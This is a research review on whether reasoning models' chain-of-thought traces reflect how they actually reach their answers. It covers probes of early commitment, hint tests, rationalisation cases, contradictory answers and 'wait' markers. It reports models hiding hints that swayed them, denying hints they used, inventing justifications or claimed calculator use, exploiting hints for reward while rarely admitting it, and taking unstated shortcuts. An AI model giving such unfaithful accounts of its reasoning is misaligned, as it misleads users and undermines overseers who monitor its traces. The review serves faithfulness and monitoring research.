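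i* = argmax Δᵢ

The theatre problem from the previous section shows how this works, with invented confidences.

| Last sentence the model has written | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0.10 | |
| 18 × 20 = 360. | 360 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 18 × 4 = 72. | 360 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| 360 + 72 = 432. | 432 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| 432 − 57 = 375. | 375 | 0.96 | **+0.56** |
| Check: 375 + 57 = 432, so 375 is right. | 375 | 0.97 | +0.01 |

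The boundary is the fourth of five sentences. Scalena and colleagues call anything after it, such as the check, epiphenomenal, meaning that it barely changes the answer's probability.

The formula can put the boundary in the wrong place because p is the model's confidence in whichever answer is leading, even if that isn't its final answer. If the model had been 0.70 confident in 432 after the third sentence, the two big changes would be +0.55 and +0.26, and the boundary would move to the third sentence, where the leading answer is still wrong. This may be rare, since in the traces that Scalena and colleagues used for a further test, cutting at the boundary always gave the same answer as the full trace.

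They applied the method to three reasoning models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence usually rose in one sentence rather than gradually. The boundary came after 43–68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions, and after only 13–23% for Gemma 4 26B.

They also tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on a 2025 mathematics competition, they changed some numbers by 1 to 5 and then forced the model to answer. It kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered 50%, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

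But the two arms of this test kept different amounts of text. When the errors came after the boundary, the model could still read the whole trace, including an intact opening that was enough to give the answer. When the errors came before it, the model had only the damaged opening, because the experimenters had deleted everything after the boundary. In the theatre problem, the first arm would corrupt the check but leave "432 − 57 = 375" intact just above it, while the second would corrupt that line and delete the check. Kang and colleagues' addition experiment showed how much a second copy of a number can matter.

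A fairer comparison would damage the opening and keep the rest of the trace. The difference would probably shrink, though we can't determine by how much from the published numbers. The later text also affects the answers, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of them.

### Does difficulty or model family matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on how hard the question is for the model, while Scalena and colleagues say that model family has the stronger effect. Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer from the start, so difficulty can make less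 difference among the questions that remain.

Another problem is that the boundary is reported as a share of the trace, so it depends on how much the model writes after settling. If two models both settle in their twentieth sentence, but one stops after 30 sentences and the other keeps rechecking until it has written 120, their boundaries are 67% and 17%. Gemma's early boundaries could therefore mean that it decides sooner or that it writes more afterwards.

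The evidence that difficulty matters also has gaps. MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ in both subject matter and difficulty, and the performativity rate on GPQA-Diamond was much higher for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1, so the model matters too. Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied difficulty within competition mathematics for a single model. DeepSeek-R1 needed a longer opening as the problems got harder. Difficulty therefore seems to affect how much the model has left to work out, while the model family may mostly affect how long it continues after working out the answer.

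A larger comparison suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the choice of model, but its measure is harder to trust. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, it used a lens to check whether the model had committed to the correct answer, defined as giving it a probability above 0.3, and then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement was between 4% and 37% on a set of planning puzzles and between 70% and 81% on GPQA-Diamond, while a statistical test on four of the models found no overall difference between those models.

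Both halves of this measure use the correct answer rather than the model's own. If a model never finds the correct answer, internally or in writing, every step counts as agreement, so a model that settles on a wrong answer before writing its first word would look perfectly aligned. Some of the alignment scores are also hard to explain by how models of different sizes reason. On one general-knowledge benchmark, Qwen2.5 scored 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 90% at 32 billion.

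Li and colleagues also report that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were steps where the reading had stabilised but the model kept writing. They call these confabulated steps. The model's committed answer never changed during these steps, but that follows almost directly from how they selected the steps. Their replacement test is more informative. Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, although individual answers can change without affecting accuracy.

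### Measuring the lead in tokens

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid both the correct answer and the probe. For a yes-or-no question, they take the model at some point in its response and add up the probability of every listed way of going on to say "yes", then do the same for "no". The difference between the logarithms of these totals is the log-odds:

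δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model commits at the first token where three conditions hold: the leading answer is the one it will eventually give, the absolute value of δ is at least 2, and that answer stays ahead at every later token. A δ of 2 corresponds to about 88% confidence if "yes" and "no" are the only possibilities. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment point and the point where a reader could identify the answer.

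The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even, using a fixed five-line format that ends with a verdict. The answer became visible after 43 tokens on average, but the model had typically committed to it about 17 tokens earlier, after about 26 tokens. When the task was to say whether one sum is larger than another, the answer appeared after about 37 tokens, but the model had committed to it about 31 tokens earlier, almost from its first words.

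The second task also helps separate commitment from correctness. The model was right only 84% of the time, but the leading answer just before the verdict always matched the one it gave. It also committed to wrong answers in advance, about 19 tokens ahead on average across eight cases. Most of the other experiments in this section either leave out wrong answers or measure something that depends on the right answer.

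A positive lead does not mean that the text in between is post-hoc. For example, once the working gives a total of 24, a reader can tell that the total is even, though the verdict may be several words away. Part of the lead may also be the time the model takes to write out the required format. Zhang and colleagues found shorter leads with a format that made the verdict easier to detect automatically. They also could not reliably change the final answer by steering δ.

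### Is a predictable answer a decision?

All of these methods find the answer that is ahead at some point in the trace. A decision would be an answer that the rest of the trace is unlikely to overturn. The distinction matters most in Cox and colleagues' experiments, where a misleading trace could overturn many of the answers. They describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it is open to being overruled.

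A model can still change its answer later in the trace after a probe shows high confidence in it. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. Its reasoning initially pointed to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in that answer after the model had gone through each option. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and the model changed its answer. A probe reading from one step earlier would have wrongly suggested that the model was committed.

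The same applies to the other measures. Scalena and colleagues found interim answers that gpt-oss-20b gave an average probability of 0.69 but later dropped. Zhang and colleagues define commitment as the point after which the leading answer never changes, which nobody can know until the final answer appears. They also found that simple rules for detecting commitment as it happens can signal it too early.

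A model might lean towards the wrong answer even in traces that end correctly. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model answered "walk" in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the answer appeared, the oracle gave "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated prompts, it gave "walk" 17% of the time.

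This would mean that the model overcame a leaning late in the six correct runs. The sample is tiny, though, and the oracle was very sensitive to wording. When given activations that included the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in 2 of 16 if asked an open question. The oracle is also a version of the same Qwen model. If it could infer the question from the activations, it might have worked out "walk" itself instead of reading it from them, and the unrelated prompts don't rule that out.

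Any probe might similarly predict the answer from something other than a decision. One precaution is to check how well the text alone predicts the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this with a model that had to choose an action or abstain. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.631. Probes on the activations did about as well, at 0.64–0.68, through the first three quarters of the trace, and reached 0.976 only at the end. Without the text-only comparison, a reader might have mistaken 0.68 for an early sign of the decision.

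Testing a probe on questions the model can't answer in advance is also useful. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without a reasoning trace, the models did little better than chance. When they wrote one, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50% until the last count and only then passed 90%. Xu and colleagues found an early signal on easier questions, but they interpret it as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it. The parity result is reassuring because a probe that detected answers everywhere would have detected one before the count was finished.

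*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) argues that an answer can be decoded from a model's activations before the model has settled on it. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must carry enough information to produce that name, even if the model is about to reject the candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer, then used both just before the model named a wrong candidate. On synthetic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, and reached 85.7% accuracy one token before.

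If this were true in general, many early readings might show only what the model was about to write. But Han and colleagues found the reverse when they gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU and pooled the activations as Boppana and colleagues had done. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option. It was still 40 points ahead at positions where no option letter had appeared yet. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not just predicting the correct answer.

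These two experiments differ in the model, the questions, the probe and the positions tested. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. For now, the early readings on MMLU seem to contain information about the model's eventual answer, but in another setting, a probe that works on MMLU may be detecting the next word instead.

### From predicting the answer to changing it

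A model might contain accurate information about its answer without using it to produce that answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave their model facts to complete, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A lens could read "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and where the model was about to answer. Swapping in another state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the information at the second position, which the lens alone would not have revealed.

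In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the same kind of control over the carries in multi-digit addition. Probes could read the carries from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the sums as it should have. Copying in activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. The model may not use the carry where the probe finds it, or the edits may have been in the wrong place, and Dalton can't tell which.

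The steering experiment by Cox and colleagues is still the best evidence that an answer that exists before the trace has an effect, though it leaves uncertainty about the final tokens and the steering failed in a reasoning model. Li and colleagues had more success with a distilled reasoning model. They removed the direction for the correct answer's token from the model's activations, and in 55% of 20 planning puzzles its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But that figure comes from the best of several settings, and removing a token's direction could make the token harder to write no matter how late the model chose it.

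## Does the model disclose what decided its answer?

Even if a probe can predict an answer before the trace begins, the trace may still accurately describe where the answer came from. To judge that, researchers need to know what decided the answer, so they usually supply the cause themselves by adding a hint to the prompt that points to one option. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

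### Asking with and without a hint

The right answer to the train question from the first section is C. The model answers C when the researcher asks the question as it stands, but B when the researcher adds the line "An expert indicates the answer is B". Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch. The second trace discloses the hint if it includes deferring to the expert as a reason for choosing B, but not if it leaves the expert out and justifies B by calculating that 11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:05. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Answers that stay the same don't count, because nobody can tell whether the hint affected them.

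Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me*, they biased prompts by, for example, arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. These biases changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. Rewarding correct answers in training raised disclosure a little, but the improvement then levelled off. When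 training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open reasoning models, several from late 2025 and early 2026, with the same kinds of hint on 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted disclosure better than model size did. Among the hint types, disclosure was lowest, at 35.5%, for consistency hints, which make it look as if the model has already given the suggested answer. It was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which present the answer as someone's opinion.

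Reasoning models seem to disclose more than ordinary chat models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the difference was significant across several types of cue, even after allowing for false positives. They suggest that rewards based on fixed rules encourage disclosure, although the levelling off that Chen and colleagues saw would limit how much such rewards can increase it.

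These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final replies, and concluded that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a trace can contain "expert" because the model is checking or dismissing the expert's suggestion. Judges found a real acknowledgement in only about half of the sycophancy cases, so many of the keyword matches probably don't admit any influence. The judges are not very reliable either, since three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and some agreed hardly more often than chance on sycophancy hints. The gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is probably too wide to come from the choice of classifier, but smaller differences between models could.

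Disclosure may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. *Lie to Me* cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a helpful hint may also find working that supports it, and then has less reason to mention the hint. Denying the hint is harder to excuse than omitting it, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models stated that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

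### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose the trace doesn't mention the hint and the model gives the hinted answer. It may have followed the hint, or it may have been going to choose that answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin, in *Catching rationalization in the act*, define three categories by comparing the answers to the two prompts. With a hint that points to B, they look like this:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
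|---|---|---|
| C | B | Motivated |
| C | C | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

Switches to an option the hint didn't suggest, such as A, were uncommon. This supports the paired design, because such switches would be common if any extra line in the prompt could change the model's answer.

The experiment used three small models (Qwen-3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, a ready-made earlier answer or a tag in the prompt's markup. The earlier answer produced the most motivated responses and the tag the fewest. Models followed the hint least often on algebra problems and most often on commonsense questions, where a wrong option is easier to defend.

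Mirtaheri and Belkin removed traces that contained words such as "hint" or "expert", then trained probes to separate motivated answers from aligned ones. They compared the probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the hinted prompt, the trace and the answer. A probe on activations from just before the trace did about as well as the monitor. A probe on activations from the end of the trace did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The pre-trace probe had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82 in a harder test, where it also had to tell motivated answers from resistant ones.

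The comparison gives the probes an advantage. Each probe learned from labelled examples of the same model, question set and kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions and a description of the hint. A stronger monitor, or one given examples, might close the gap. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour than planted hints and is less encouraging about looking inside the model. On the same Qwen model with reasoning enabled, its interpretability tools did not improve on a baseline that had only the transcript.

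The probes could also do well without detecting the hint's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option of each question in turn, and an answer is aligned only if the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. For a reasonably accurate model, that is usually the correct option, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct. Such a probe would still be useful for flagging suspicious answers, but its success would be poor evidence that the model had committed to the hint before writing. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes use or whether those features affect the answer.

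Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, accuracy in one middle layer was 99% at the start of the trace, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose back to 95% near the end. They interpret this U shape as the model returning to the hint when it is about to answer. The answer itself could explain part of the final rise, since a model that follows the hint is about to write the hinted letter, but it can't explain all of it, because accuracy at the end was also high when the model did not follow the hint.

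The dip in the middle is harder to interpret, because the hint may have influenced that part of the trace without showing up in this test. Attention heads can read the hint from the prompt at any point, even if the current token's activations don't contain it. Single-token probes also did badly on the long traces that Boppana and colleagues studied.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

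Researchers at Anthropic found a more direct case of rationalisation in 2025 by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its output. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, they gave the model a difficult calculation with a wrong solution and asked it to double-check. The model's written reasoning supported the wrong solution, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. For instance, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested 4, the value before it has to be 0.8. A reader checking that step would find that 0.8 × 5 does equal 4.

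This is stronger evidence than an explanation that leaves out what influenced the answer, because it shows where the false step came from. But it is one case, and the team presented examples where its method had worked, so it can't show how often models do this.

The model gave another false account when it was given the same problem without a suggested solution. Its written reasoning described using a calculator, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had guessed. A hint test would not detect this, because there was no hint for the model to leave out.

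### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Tests with planted hints also don't show whether models conceal anything when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary factual questions in two forms, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that answers Yes to both or No to both contradicts itself.

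For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 traces, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, instead of comparing hemispheres as it had for the first question.

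Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5%;
- the question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that lean.

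| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking (1,024 tokens) | 0.04% |

An abstract on the website of MATS, the research programme that supported the work, also reports 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o. The Llama version that wasn't trained to please users did worse than the one that was, which suggests that such training isn't the only cause.

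The lowest figure, 0.04%, represents two unfaithful pairs, and it is low partly because the model often declined to answer. With a budget of 1,024 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, for some questions, the model invented reasons for a Yes or No in the longer traces but admitted in the shorter ones that it didn't know.

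Rates this low also depend on the choice of questions. Earlier versions of the work reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, and removing ambiguous question pairs lowered the range to 0.04% to 13.5%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, but it could explain much of the remaining rate in the best reasoning models.

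A contradiction doesn't by itself show that the answer came first. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a film's release date as 1994 for one wording and 1997 for the other, and answers from those dates, both traces accurately describe how it reached its answers. This could explain the 52% of unfaithful pairs in the typical model where the facts changed and the argument didn't, but not the 18% where only the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that probes could partly detect the lean towards Yes or No before the trace began, but they leave the direction of causation open.

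They also looked for undisclosed shortcuts in mathematics, using 215 problems from the Putnam competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In all three pairs of models they tested, the reasoning model took these shortcuts less often than the ordinary one. The strongest models recognised their own flagged steps as illogical when shown them in a new conversation. This doesn't prove that they represented the steps as errors while writing them.

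### When the influence is the model's own first guess

Models may also argue for whatever they were inclined to answer, with no hint and no general lean towards Yes or No. Psychologists call the human version of this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the probabilities that a model gives the n options without a trace as its prior belief. They measure how strong the belief is by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

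H = −(1 / log n) Σ P(Aᵢ) log P(Aᵢ)

A model that gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a strong belief, with an entropy of 0.12. One that gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.92.

On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B tended to write shorter traces when its beliefs were stronger. These traces contained more reasoning for the chosen answer and less against the alternatives, and were more likely to end up supporting the model's original answer. Writing a trace lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra, where a prior opinion helps less.

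Rationalisation would produce this pattern, but so would easy questions. A model is usually confident because it knows the answer, and a known answer needs little explanation. Wan and colleagues also calculated these correlations from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which removes most of the variation between individual questions and can make a weak relationship look strong.

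Wan and colleagues' experiment with swapped traces is more convincing. They had one model answer questions using a trace written by another, and selected questions where the trace supported a different answer from the reading model's own first choice. When OLMo2-7B read Mistral's traces on commonsense questions, it followed them 50% of the time if its own belief was strong and 78% if it was weak. With the roles reversed, the figures were 51% and 83%. Because the reading model did not write the trace, these differences can't come from how a confident model writes. They suggest that a trace has less influence on the answer when the model already holds a strong belief, although ignoring a trace is sensible if the trace is wrong. The study tested three small chat models and no reasoning models that revisit their own conclusions.

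### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to how researchers interpret hint tests. A model's computation is spread over many components that work in parallel, and a trace compresses it into a single sequence of text, so the trace has to leave something out. They argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because the reasons it does give could still be real.

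Compression may explain why a trace omits many influences, but it doesn't easily explain a missing hint. The test counts only answers that changed when the hint was added, so the hint made the difference. Under Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion, a trace should include such a factor.

To support their case, Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. With three small chat models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the traces for switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then tested these traces in two other ways. First, they replaced the trace with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the suggested option. Second, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, it did for at least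 half of the traces.

The forgetting test is easy to pass because one influential step is enough, and it applies only when the model gives the hinted answer with or without the trace. More importantly, neither test measures disclosure. The train answer in the first section, which the model copied through the text, would correctly pass the dots test and correctly fail the hint test.

#### Asking more than once

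Zaman and Srivastava also reason that, if a trace omits the hint only because it is a selective summary, then sampling more traces should eventually produce one that includes it. They sampled each prompt 128 times and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

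where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the score for gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in the markup or in black squares, more samples made little difference. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three.

A model can score 0.9 even if it leaves the hint out of most of its traces. If it mentioned the hint in a random 13% of them, it would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. Someone who read a single trace would still find no mention of it 87% of the time.

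Zaman and Srivastava argue that the measure does more than pick out occasional disclosures, because the score rises steadily with k and stays flat for some hints. Neither observation supports this, since the score can't fall as k grows, and it would also stay flat if disclosure were random but very rare. If one trace in a thousand disclosed the hint, the chance of seeing a disclosure in 16 attempts would be less than 2%. The experiment also doesn't support the claim in their abstract that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight token limits, because they increased the number of traces and not the length of each one.

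The language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was often wrong, which adds more doubt. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions. That check doesn't cover faithful@k, where false alarms accumulate because one reported mention is enough.

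#### Separating the hint's two routes

Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. The method combines prompts and traces from the two conditions. With invented numbers for the train question and a hint that points to B, it works like this:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
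| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.05 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

Changing only the prompt gives a direct effect of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and changing only the trace gives an indirect effect of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when the markup gave the answer away, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the traces are not purely post-hoc. In Qwen-3-32B, the traces written with the markup hint made the hinted answer less likely.

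This does rule out the idea that such traces have no effect on the answer. It doesn't show that they disclose what decided it, because a successful rationalisation would produce the same result. If the hint leads a model to write that 11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:05, that sentence will raise the probability of B for any model that reads it. Zaman and Srivastava themselves describe the hint test as a useful check on whether a model reports a known influence. They are right that leaving the hint out of a trace doesn't prove the stated reasons false. A model might compare two options on their merits, find them close, and choose the one the professor favoured. Its trace would then give real reasons but omit the decisive one, so a reader could check every step and still not know that the model would have chosen differently without the professor's opinion.

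## Does "wait" mean the model is reconsidering?

Reasoning traces often contain words like "wait", "hmm" and "actually", which suggest that the model is reconsidering something it has written. These revision markers became several times more frequent during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, and Guo and colleagues described an "aha moment" in which the model seemed to learn to re-evaluate its work. If they are right, a "wait" is a sign that the model hasn't settled on an answer.

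The idea that "wait" means the model is reconsidering combines three claims: that words like "wait" are more common in traces where the model is unsure, that they coincide with a change of mind, and that writing them causes the model to change its mind. Some of the experiments that seem to contradict each other tested different claims.

### Where the word comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for "wait" in the training histories of open models. They started with 18 runs in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the finished model wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it 4 times in almost 2.4 million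 tokens.

Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. Qwen2.5-32B, the base for two of these runs, scored 10.8% with one run's prompt and 50.4% with the other's. But the run that started from 50.4% still reached 83.8% with no "wait" in the sampled answers, so a model can improve a lot without using the word.

Fine-tuning on existing reasoning traces has a very different effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way whose base models didn't use "wait", 13 adopted it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. It still wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, enough to count as adopting the word under the threshold used for the reinforcement-learning runs. Using the same threshold for both groups would make the contrast even sharper.

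The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could see when the model began using "wait" often. It wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, but about 4 times per 1,000 after the next stage, when the developers added reasoning traces to the training data.

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the rate of "wait" in a model that already writes it, depending on the recipe. OLMo-3's own recipe raised the rate from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000 tokens, whereas a recipe that Kou and colleagues ran from the same base lowered it slightly. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". Reinforcement learning then removed the word completely while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. However, this is little evidence about real reconsideration,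 because the word may have served no purpose in those traces. Kou and colleagues could replace it with "Next," in the same traces for a comparison run.

How often a model writes "wait" is therefore mostly evidence about its training text. A model that doesn't use the word might still reconsider in other words. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost all the sentence-opening markers in the finished models were "however", which can also introduce a correction. A model that copied "wait" from other traces may also have learned when to use it.

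### Does it follow mistakes?

To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues took a run of correct steps and made a copy containing one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. The hit rate H is the share of flawed versions after which the model wrote a marker. The false-alarm rate F is the share for the correct versions. Two standard scores combine them:

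d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the marker appears equally often after both. Bias, c, measures how readily the model writes the marker, and a lower c means it does so more readily.

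| Model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Invented model B | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Model B's "wait" distinguishes errors from correct passages no better than model A's. Model B writes the word after more of the errors, but also after half of the correct passages. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made "wait" a better signal of errors and also led the model to write it more freely.

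Even the improved signal is weak when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 passages contain an error. At OLMo-3's final rates, "wait" would follow about 37 of those and about 241 of the 950 correct passages, so only 13% of the "waits" would follow a mistake. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved both before and after this training, it used the word 10 times before and 36 times after. The earlier answer included "Wait, is that correct?", while the later one included "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right.

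The test also can't show whether the model has already settled on an answer. A "wait" after an error could come from real checking or from defending an answer the model had already chosen, as could the corrections in Kang and colleagues' addition experiment.

### Is it commoner when the model is unsure?

Boppana and colleagues compared markers with their probe's confidence in the model's final answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label "inflection points" in each trace (steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something). They separated the always-confident traces, where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, from the rest.

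| Model, on MMLU-Redux | Inflection points per step, always-confident traces | Inflection points per step, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

So inflection points were about twice as common when the model was less sure. The abstract makes the much stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large belief shifts. But traces where the probe's reading stayed steady throughout still had 0.020 inflection points per step, or one every 50 steps.

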